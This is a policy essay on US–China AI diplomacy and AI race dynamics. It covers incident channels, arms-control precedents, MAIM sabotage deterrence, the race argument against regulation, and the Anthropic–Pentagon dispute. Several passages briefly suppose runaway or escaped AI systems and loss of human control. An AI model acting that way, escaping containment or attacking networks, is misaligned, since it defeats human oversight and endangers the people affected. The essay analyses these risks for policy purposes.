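Under Donald Trump, the United States and China returned to the subject of AI through trade talks. In Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Those talks did not cover chip export controls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade-talks mechanism.

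Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September for a state visit. Afterwards each government published its own account of what they had agreed on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
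| Communication channel for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump prefers to call AI of every kind "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean that the talks are only about systems far beyond human ability.

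The difference in wording probably matters less than what both texts omit. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says the plan appeared in a Chinese statement that gave few details.

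Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, noticed the same gaps and set out an agenda for November in an article that 华尔街见闻 carried as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("what the November AI dialogue will discuss"). It argued that the two countries first had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then need rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens if a country fails to report one.

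In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a similar purpose. He said the leaders' forthcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

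Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and hugging briefly. But on AI, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

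The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's report of his remarks does not mention the testing practices he had expected to exchange. He did say American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

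The incident channel is a sensible response to private information. If a runaway AI system attacked Chinese networks from an American data centre, a quick call could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The channel does not address the commitment problem, because neither government has promised to build anything more slowly. Warnings also have the drawback that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a country that reports an escaped model reveals something about how capable its models are and how poorly it contains them.

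Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Still, three meetings between the presidents in seven months are more than most people would have predicted during the 2025 trade war.

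### When Cold War rivals agreed

People who hope for an AI treaty often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements despite being at least as hostile as the United States and China are now. The obvious candidates for what those agreements had in common are shared fear, workable verification and détente (the easing of relations in the 1970s).

Fear seems to have led the American and Soviet governments to negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis and well before détente. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without an on-site inspection. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year, the Soviets offered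 two or three, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The two governments were as afraid of each other in one negotiation as in the other, so the ease of checking probably explains much of why only the limited ban succeeded, although weapons designers on both sides also wanted to keep testing.

In their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers and missile defences, which satellites could see, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both added many more over the following years. Détente may have helped the two countries sign, but they still needed a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no inspections and did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

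The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went much further. Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah and American inspectors beside one at Votkinsk, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Banning the whole class of missile made checking easier, because any missile found after the deadline would prove a violation. Politics also mattered, since Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a degree of openness that his predecessors had rejected for decades.

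So verification has the best claim to be the deciding condition, with fear supplying the motive and better relations widening what each side will tolerate. I would not press this too hard on a handful of treaties, particularly as governments tend to sign away weapons they care less about. -- 

Satellites can reveal a large AI data centre but not what it computes. A treaty that limited buildings or chips would therefore resemble the agreements of 1972, and developers could respond as the missile designers did, by getting more out of each permitted building or chip.

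A less ambitious agreement from 1971 is a better precedent for the present talks. It required Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement needed no inspectors, and it defined which incidents required notification, which the AI channel still does not do.

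### Attacking before the rival gets ahead

The commitment problem is most dangerous when one state expects another to overtake it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 in each of the next two decades, and the winner of a war keeps it for both decades. State A has a 70% chance of winning a war today. If State B builds superintelligence, A's chance will drop to 20% in the second decade. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 10.

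If A attacks now, it can expect 140 − 10 = 130. If it waits, B can offer it at most the whole prize for the first decade, worth 100. In the second decade, B will need to leave A only 20 − 10 = 10, because A could then expect no more from fighting. Waiting is worth at most 110, so A attacks. Both states would be better off splitting the prize 70 to 30 in A's favor in each decade than fighting, but B would have no reason to keep a promise to do so once it was strong.

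If A's chance would drop only to 50%, waiting could be worth up to 140, and concessions could keep the peace. The danger therefore comes from a large and sudden shift. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, could cause such a shift, so the risk of war depends heavily on whether one happens.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes several ways that fear of such a shift could lead to war. An advanced system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile, which would cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. Even an unfounded fear of this could make leaders quicker to shoot in a crisis. A weaker state might hand launch decisions to machines so that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A government could also enter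 a confrontation without knowing that an enemy's secret cyberattacks had already compromised its forces.

Fearon himself is less worried. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a 2025 essay in a RAND volume, he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, A's chances never drop as far as in the example. Others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. But a government acts on what it believes will happen, and it may not share Fearon's confidence.

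Past responses to rivals' nuclear programmes are somewhat reassuring. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in 2025, but neither country attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States left the Soviet bomb programme alone in the 1940s, and it considered attacking China's in the early 1960s but decided against it. The United States and China can now both retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, citing a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), argues that it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity.

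Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have no reason to attack anyone over it, so warnings meant to make governments take AI risk seriously could make preventive war more likely if they convinced officials that whoever built superintelligence first would rule. According to the paper, an attack would be most likely if a rival's systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. It notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

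### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to use the threat of attack to create stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

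Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying, then launch covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and finally bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no government would make the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already more or less in this position. They want governments to make this standoff safer by spelling out how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

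If it worked, MAIM would ease the commitment problem without a treaty, because a state that could wreck its rival's project wouldn't need to trust its rival's promise. But the trigger is harder to identify than in nuclear deterrence, where it is the use of a weapon. Under MAIM, a state has to act while its rival is still developing AI, and nobody has defined the point at which ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance. A government that draws the line too early will attack commercial projects, and one that draws it too late may find that its rival already has what it wants.

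Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded the same year that mutual sabotage probably won't work. Much of the disagreement is about whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme or only delay it. A developer that keeps copies of its model in several places can start again after an attack. It can also move its chips underground, but a rival that sees the construction begin may strike while it still can, so this kind of deterrence could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent.

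The scheme is more convincing as a warning to governments planning to race openly for superintelligence than as a permanent arrangement between two nuclear powers with poor information about each other's laboratories. It gives a government planning such a race reason to expect resistance well before it wins, and therefore reason to negotiate.

### Taiwan, and what a war would do to AI

Rivalry over AI might lead to a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which Beijing claims as its own territory. An AI race would raise the value of Taiwan's chip factories to both China and the United States, which could make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

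American export controls have an uncertain effect on this danger. They make China more dependent on building its own chips, and because China can't buy the best Taiwanese chips, it would lose less if Taiwan's factories stopped working. Bessent says the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them. But a war would also threaten China's trade, cities and government, which matter much more than the chips.

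It is unclear whether war would speed up the development of AI or slow it down. Governments at war spend freely, keep secrets and tolerate accidents they would not accept in peacetime. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years. In wartime, a government could take over the leading AI companies' data centres and drop any test that delayed a useful weapon. Officials could classify evidence of misbehaviour, and agreeing with the enemy to slow down would be nearly impossible.

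A blockade or a few missiles could halt Taiwan's chip production, and replacing it would take years because new factories need rare machines and experienced engineers. Factories elsewhere, including in Arizona, would make up only part of the loss. Developers could not keep building larger data centres, so AI development everywhere might slow down, whatever governments wanted.

The two effects could easily follow one another. Chips already in data centres would keep running for years, so both governments could hurry with the hardware they had while the supply of new chips dried up. The danger would depend on how close AI was to superintelligence when the war began. If superintelligence still required several more generations of chips, the war would delay it but do terrible harm. The shortage would come too late to prevent a reckless final push if the existing chips were enough.

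## The argument for staying ahead and its use against regulation

If hostile governments can't agree to slow down together, a country might still gain time for safety work by getting so far ahead that it can slow down alone without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Officials and companies in Washington have since used talk of a race to oppose safety rules, even though Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly to make time for safety work.

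### The case for a democratic lead

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers could build superintelligence within years, and the first country to have it could dominate all the others.
2. China will make a serious attempt to build it, even if it has not started.
3. Controlling superintelligence is hard enough that a careful developer will need to stop at critical moments and do extra work.
4. A country that is clearly winning can get its rivals to accept safety rules.
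5. The world will be safer and freer if a democracy gets there first.

Aschenbrenner supports the military premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough.

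The safety premise also depends on the length of the lead. Aschenbrenner imagines a developer delaying for half a year in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or moving much of its computing power from making models stronger to aligning them. He thinks a country with a two-year lead could do this, but one with a two-month lead would be too frightened to try. In the two-team race model, a longer lead also leaves more room for caution, at least when each side knows the other's strength.

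He calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that fears superintelligence will also see how much it could gain by breaking the treaty. He would therefore have the United States wait to negotiate until it was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his description of this offer at length.

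Aschenbrenner fears that if China won instead, the result would be a dictatorship that nobody could remove, because robot soldiers and police would never join a coup or an uprising. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and trusts a system that can correct its mistakes.

The most important later defender of this argument is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In 2024 he hoped that democracies could turn superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991". By January 2026 he was more worried about his own side. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me" and that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States. He also calls AI companies the next tier of risk. He thinks democracies have to stay ahead of autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

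### Whether a leader would spend its lead

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant most of these premises for the sake of argument and try to show that racing is still a mistake. They start with a common reply from defenders of racing, that safety research needs strong models because researchers learn more from studying them and the models can do some of the research. On this view, slowing AI development would slow alignment research too.

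They answer that speed gives researchers less time with each generation of models. If racing doubles the pace, a new model replaces the old one in half the time, and researchers have done less safety work by the time any given level of capability arrives. This assumes that the race doesn't also bring in many more safety researchers, but a government in a hurry would probably put most of its new money into capabilities. Much safety research consists of testing for danger, and finding it is of little use to a developer that can't stop. Legislation and treaties also take time, and better models don't speed them up much.

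These are good objections to racing as fast as possible, but weaker ones to having a lead, because the purpose of a lead is to let the developer stop when a test goes badly.

Whether the leading American company would pause depends on its lead over domestic competitors as well as Chinese ones. Suppose it is six months ahead of the best Chinese company but only one month ahead of an American competitor. If it pauses alone for three months, the American competitor overtakes it, but the country keeps most of its lead over China. The United States can use that lead to slow down only if all the leading American companies slow down together, which would take an agreement between them or a government order. The argument that a lead makes AI safer therefore depends on strong domestic regulation.

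Aschenbrenner saw the problem and expected the government to take over the leading laboratories. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds that they were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls did not match the security response he expected.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the present American government would use a lead to work on alignment at all. The Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. In early 2025 it set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, a group that included most of the government's AI staff. Companies may be more willing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that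 Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though this is a chief executive's account of his own company.

The lead may also be smaller than the argument supposes, because a rival that can copy the leader's model is never far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies reach level two or three, while only level five would keep out the best-resourced foreign spies. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger and wants much tighter security at the laboratories.

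Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that locking them down would only exchange one problem for another. If China can steal the work, the American lead disappears. If it can't, and it believes that superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it has a reason to attack the project. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China has not grasped what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is no race to win.
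- The United States hides how far it has got, which is hard when a project needs so much power, so many chips and so many people.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, in which case the race is close and nobody has months to spare for safety.

This is the best objection to the idea that a lead can be both large and safe. It is weaker than it looks, because a nuclear-armed rival might be alarmed and still not dare to attack. A defender of the idea could also accept the first condition and argue for building a lead before Beijing takes notice.

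### Winning first and negotiating later

Aschenbrenner's plan for a deal with China has a commitment problem. The United States would promise non-interference once it had become able to overthrow the Chinese government. China could not enforce this promise and would have strong reason to resist earlier, while it still could. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes China would not start a preventive war, and would then either accept American terms or be disarmed without more harm than the United States could bear. Stafford and Trager's model of sharing AI discoveries supports the concern about commitment, since in their example a leader that gets too far ahead would rather race than keep an agreement.

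Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained weaker states, and the United States negotiated it with its main rival, the Soviet Union, which kept its bombs. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer test. The United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. Defenders can fairly reply that the American nuclear advantage was small and brief, and that superintelligence would give far more leverage. Rivals would find it harder to refuse an offer backed by that much leverage, but they would also have more reason to doubt the promise that came with it.

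### If the leading democracy is in decline

Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, "assuming the US maintains this character", meaning that it stays liberal and democratic. They doubt that it would, because the few people in control of a system that could defeat foreign armies would also be stronger than everyone else in their own country, and could carry out a coup far more easily. A race adds to the danger because a hurried, secret project leaves no time for public debate about who should control the result.

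An example with invented numbers shows how much democratic decline matters here. Suppose a Chinese victory would have a 90% chance of leading to a lasting dictatorship, and an American victory a 5% chance. Racing raises the United States' chance of winning from 70% to 80%, but it adds 6 percentage points to the chance that people lose control of AI, which the United States considers as bad as a lasting dictatorship.

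| Chance of lasting dictatorship | Without racing | With racing | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy American democracy (5% if it wins) | 30.5% | 22% | 8.5 points |
| Declining American democracy (40% if it wins) | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

If American democracy is healthy, the gain from racing is 8.5 points, which outweighs the extra 6 points of risk. If it is declining, the gain is 5 points and racing does more harm than good, even though an American victory is still much better than a Chinese one. That advantage over a Chinese victory is therefore not enough to justify racing, because the case also depends on the state of American courts, elections and agencies.

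Defenders of staying ahead can reasonably answer that even a declining democracy holds elections the government might lose, and it may recover, whereas a dictatorship armed with superintelligence may be permanent. Aschenbrenner's faith in error correction would support this answer. But executive aggrandizement removes the means of correction, and a leader who acquired superintelligence before the next election might make the democracy's decline permanent too.

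### How much depends on the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their case in a set of payoffs for a country deciding whether to race. They begin with the view of someone who favours racing, then lower two of the payoffs as they argue that a race is more dangerous than it seems and that coming first may not bring dominance:

| Payoff to a country | Racer's view | Counting the dangers | Doubting the prize |
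|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back, but it doesn't lose anything either. If there is any chance that the rival will race, racing still has the higher expected payoff, so these payoffs alone don't defeat the case for racing. The argument against racing also needs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

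They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but they can illustrate how large this effect has to be. Suppose China has a 20% chance of holding back if the United States races. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 to the United States. Holding back is worth three times the chance that China holds back too, so that chance has to rise from 20% to about 47% for holding back to be worth as much as racing.

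*The Manhattan Trap* gives a similar example, in which the American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. The government also believes that China is 20% likely to build superintelligence if America abstains, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. A government with these beliefs will race. An agreement or better information about China would change its decision only by lowering the 20% estimate to below 10%.

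### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the estimate of China's intentions is badly wrong. He says the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in Chinese public statements or in the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. Some Americans probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and they compare it to earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

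Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that neither side was racing to build AGI. Governments were putting relatively little money into frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models had openly downloadable weights, which a state racing for dominance would be unlikely to give away. The "AI Plus" programme that China's State Council issued in August 2025 is consistent with their view. It set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services, a goal that doesn't require superintelligence.

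The evidence on the other side mostly concerns companies. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the firms explicitly aiming at superintelligence, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. One of the signs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum relied on has also weakened. AsiaOne reported that China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, although the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases.

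Aschenbrenner's evidence is about what China could do, and he never claimed that Beijing had already begun doing it. In a decade, China built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He compared China to Google in late 2022, which looked far behind OpenAI until it made AI a priority.

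Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right about the Chinese government's public record, and Aschenbrenner is right that it is risky to rely on that record. A secret programme would leave few statements to study, though it would still need many chips and engineers, and foreign intelligence services might notice. The evidence does rule out the common assertion that a race is inevitable because China is already in one. Chinese officials read American strategy documents, so American officials may bring the race about if they act on that assertion.

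### The race argument in American policy

Politicians and companies oppose safety rules with a version of the argument for staying ahead. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this version the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). It is the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. A government that believed this would never give up any of its lead for safety, however long the lead became.

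Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the argument for staying ahead and rejects them all. The first is that a lead lasts. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to early 2025. The second is that rules slow developers down much. He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. But much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, and a limit on how fast a company may train its models would slow it down by design. The third is that speed without safeguards makes a country safer. He argues that it exposes the country first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

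His point about leads can also be used against him. If capabilities spread within months, American rules will not keep Americans safe from models built elsewhere. This is an argument for international rules, but opponents of national rules can also use it.

The race argument was already common in Washington when Donald Trump returned to office. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In March, OpenAI warned the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited the race with China to argue against restrictions on training models with copyrighted material. Copyright has little to do with catastrophic risk, which suggests that a company can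 easily use the argument against any rule it dislikes.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. It also called for research into how models work and for tests of whether they threaten national security. Talk of a race therefore did not rule out all safety work, but counted mainly against binding rules on companies.

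The sharpest fight was over state laws, because Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier AI and states had begun to write their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters warned that without this provision the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. California then passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York later passed a similar law.

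Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. The order described the United States as being in a race with adversaries for supremacy, set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House also published recommendations for a national law that would override many of them.

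The race with China is a weak reason for overriding laws like California's. Publishing a document and reporting incidents probably delays a large developer by a few weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. The expense of complying with fifty different laws, especially for small companies, is a better reason, but it would exist even if China had no AI industry. A single federal standard would solve that problem and could be stricter than any state's. Overriding state laws without setting a federal standard would leave fewer rules.

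Few experiments have tested whether talk of a race changes what voters want. The closest is a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave some people a short text about an AI arms race with China before asking about policy. People who read about the dangers of an arms race supported cooperating with China more than investing more in military AI. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about safety rules for companies, and most participants had never used anything like today's AI.

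### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2026, some of the people who had done most to promote a democratic lead in AI began asking to give up part of it. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a slower pace of AI development. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that it came days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to agree. Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators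 the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Trump played down the call. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he proclaimed, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. At the end of September he brought the companies to the White House to sign the accord, which Gan expects will not slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

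In November, Amodei set out what a law should contain. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training runs. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

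This plan is close to Aschenbrenner's original idea of using a lead to make time for safety work, but with a law to make every American company do it at once. If the United States were six months ahead, two 90-day waits would use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed down as well. This is presumably why Amodei pairs the plan with export controls and talks with Beijing.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. In October he had made a more specific complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that this threshold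 would eventually catch much smaller companies. He has a point, because outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above the threshold, and computing gets cheaper every year.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and paperwork burden a small company more than a rich one, so they could protect Anthropic. A compulsory wait before using the strongest model to build the next would hurt the front-runner most, since companies behind it could use the time to catch up. Karpf (2026) also criticises Amodei, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He shares Sacks's distrust of Anthropic's motives, but where Sacks concludes that the rules should be narrower, Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and wants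 rules that companies don't write.

On 1 December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

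## What democratic checks do for AI safety and how they weaken

The law Amodei proposed in November 2026 would need a legislature to pass it, an agency to enforce it and courts willing to hold the government to it. Executive aggrandizement weakens all three, along with the elections and the press that keep pressure on them. These five checks guard against different dangers, and leaders disable them in different ways.

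### Elections and public opinion

Elections work well against harms that voters can see, such as lost jobs or higher electricity bills, but poorly against a dangerous training run, since few voters will hear of it before something goes wrong. A leader can weaken elections without cancelling any, and they no longer work as a check once a government can lose most of its support and still keep power. Hungary's government rewrote the electoral rules after 2010 while its allies bought up newspapers and broadcasters, and in 2014 it won two thirds of the seats in parliament with 45% of the vote.

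*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought development was too slow. Federal policy nonetheless leans toward faster development, as shown by the threats against state AI laws and a September accord that sets no limit on speed.

This gap doesn't by itself show democratic decline. Suppose 64 of every 100 voters want slower development but only three would change their vote over it. A candidate who takes their side gains at most three votes, and may lose more if AI companies pay for ads attacking her on crime. Someone can also think AI is moving too fast and still want the United States to stay ahead of China. It would be more worrying if a majority this large lasted through several elections and no governing party acted on it.

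### Legislatures

A legislature can pass rules against known dangers that bind every developer, summon executives and generals to testify, and refuse to fund a military project. Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier AI, so its main contribution has been to leave state laws in place when the White House wanted to override them.

A law may not be enough if the president won't enforce it. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the deadline until a deal went through a year later. Many people disliked the law and some welcomed the delay, but a president who can suspend a technology law for a year could also suspend a compulsory 90-day wait between AI models. If officials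 openly ignore a safety law and Congress neither cuts their budgets nor removes them from their jobs, Congress has failed as a check.

### Courts and the Anthropic dispute

Courts can stop a government from acting illegally, for instance when it unlawfully punishes a developer for being cautious. They can act only when somebody sues, and they decide whether conduct is legal, not whether a model is safe. Leaders weaken courts by appointing loyal judges or disobeying orders. They can also invoke national security, an area where even independent judges tend to defer to the government. If a government openly defied a final judgment, that would be the clearest sign that the courts had failed as a check.

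The most important test so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn officials told the company to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

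Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with hostile foreign suppliers in mind. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

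Amodei refused in public on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

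Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It did so on 9 March.

| 2026 | District court in San Francisco (section 3252) | D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington (2018 supply-chain law) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency request | 26 March: Lin suspends the designation and both bans | 8 April: the judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin rules for Anthropic | 25 September: the judges rule for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
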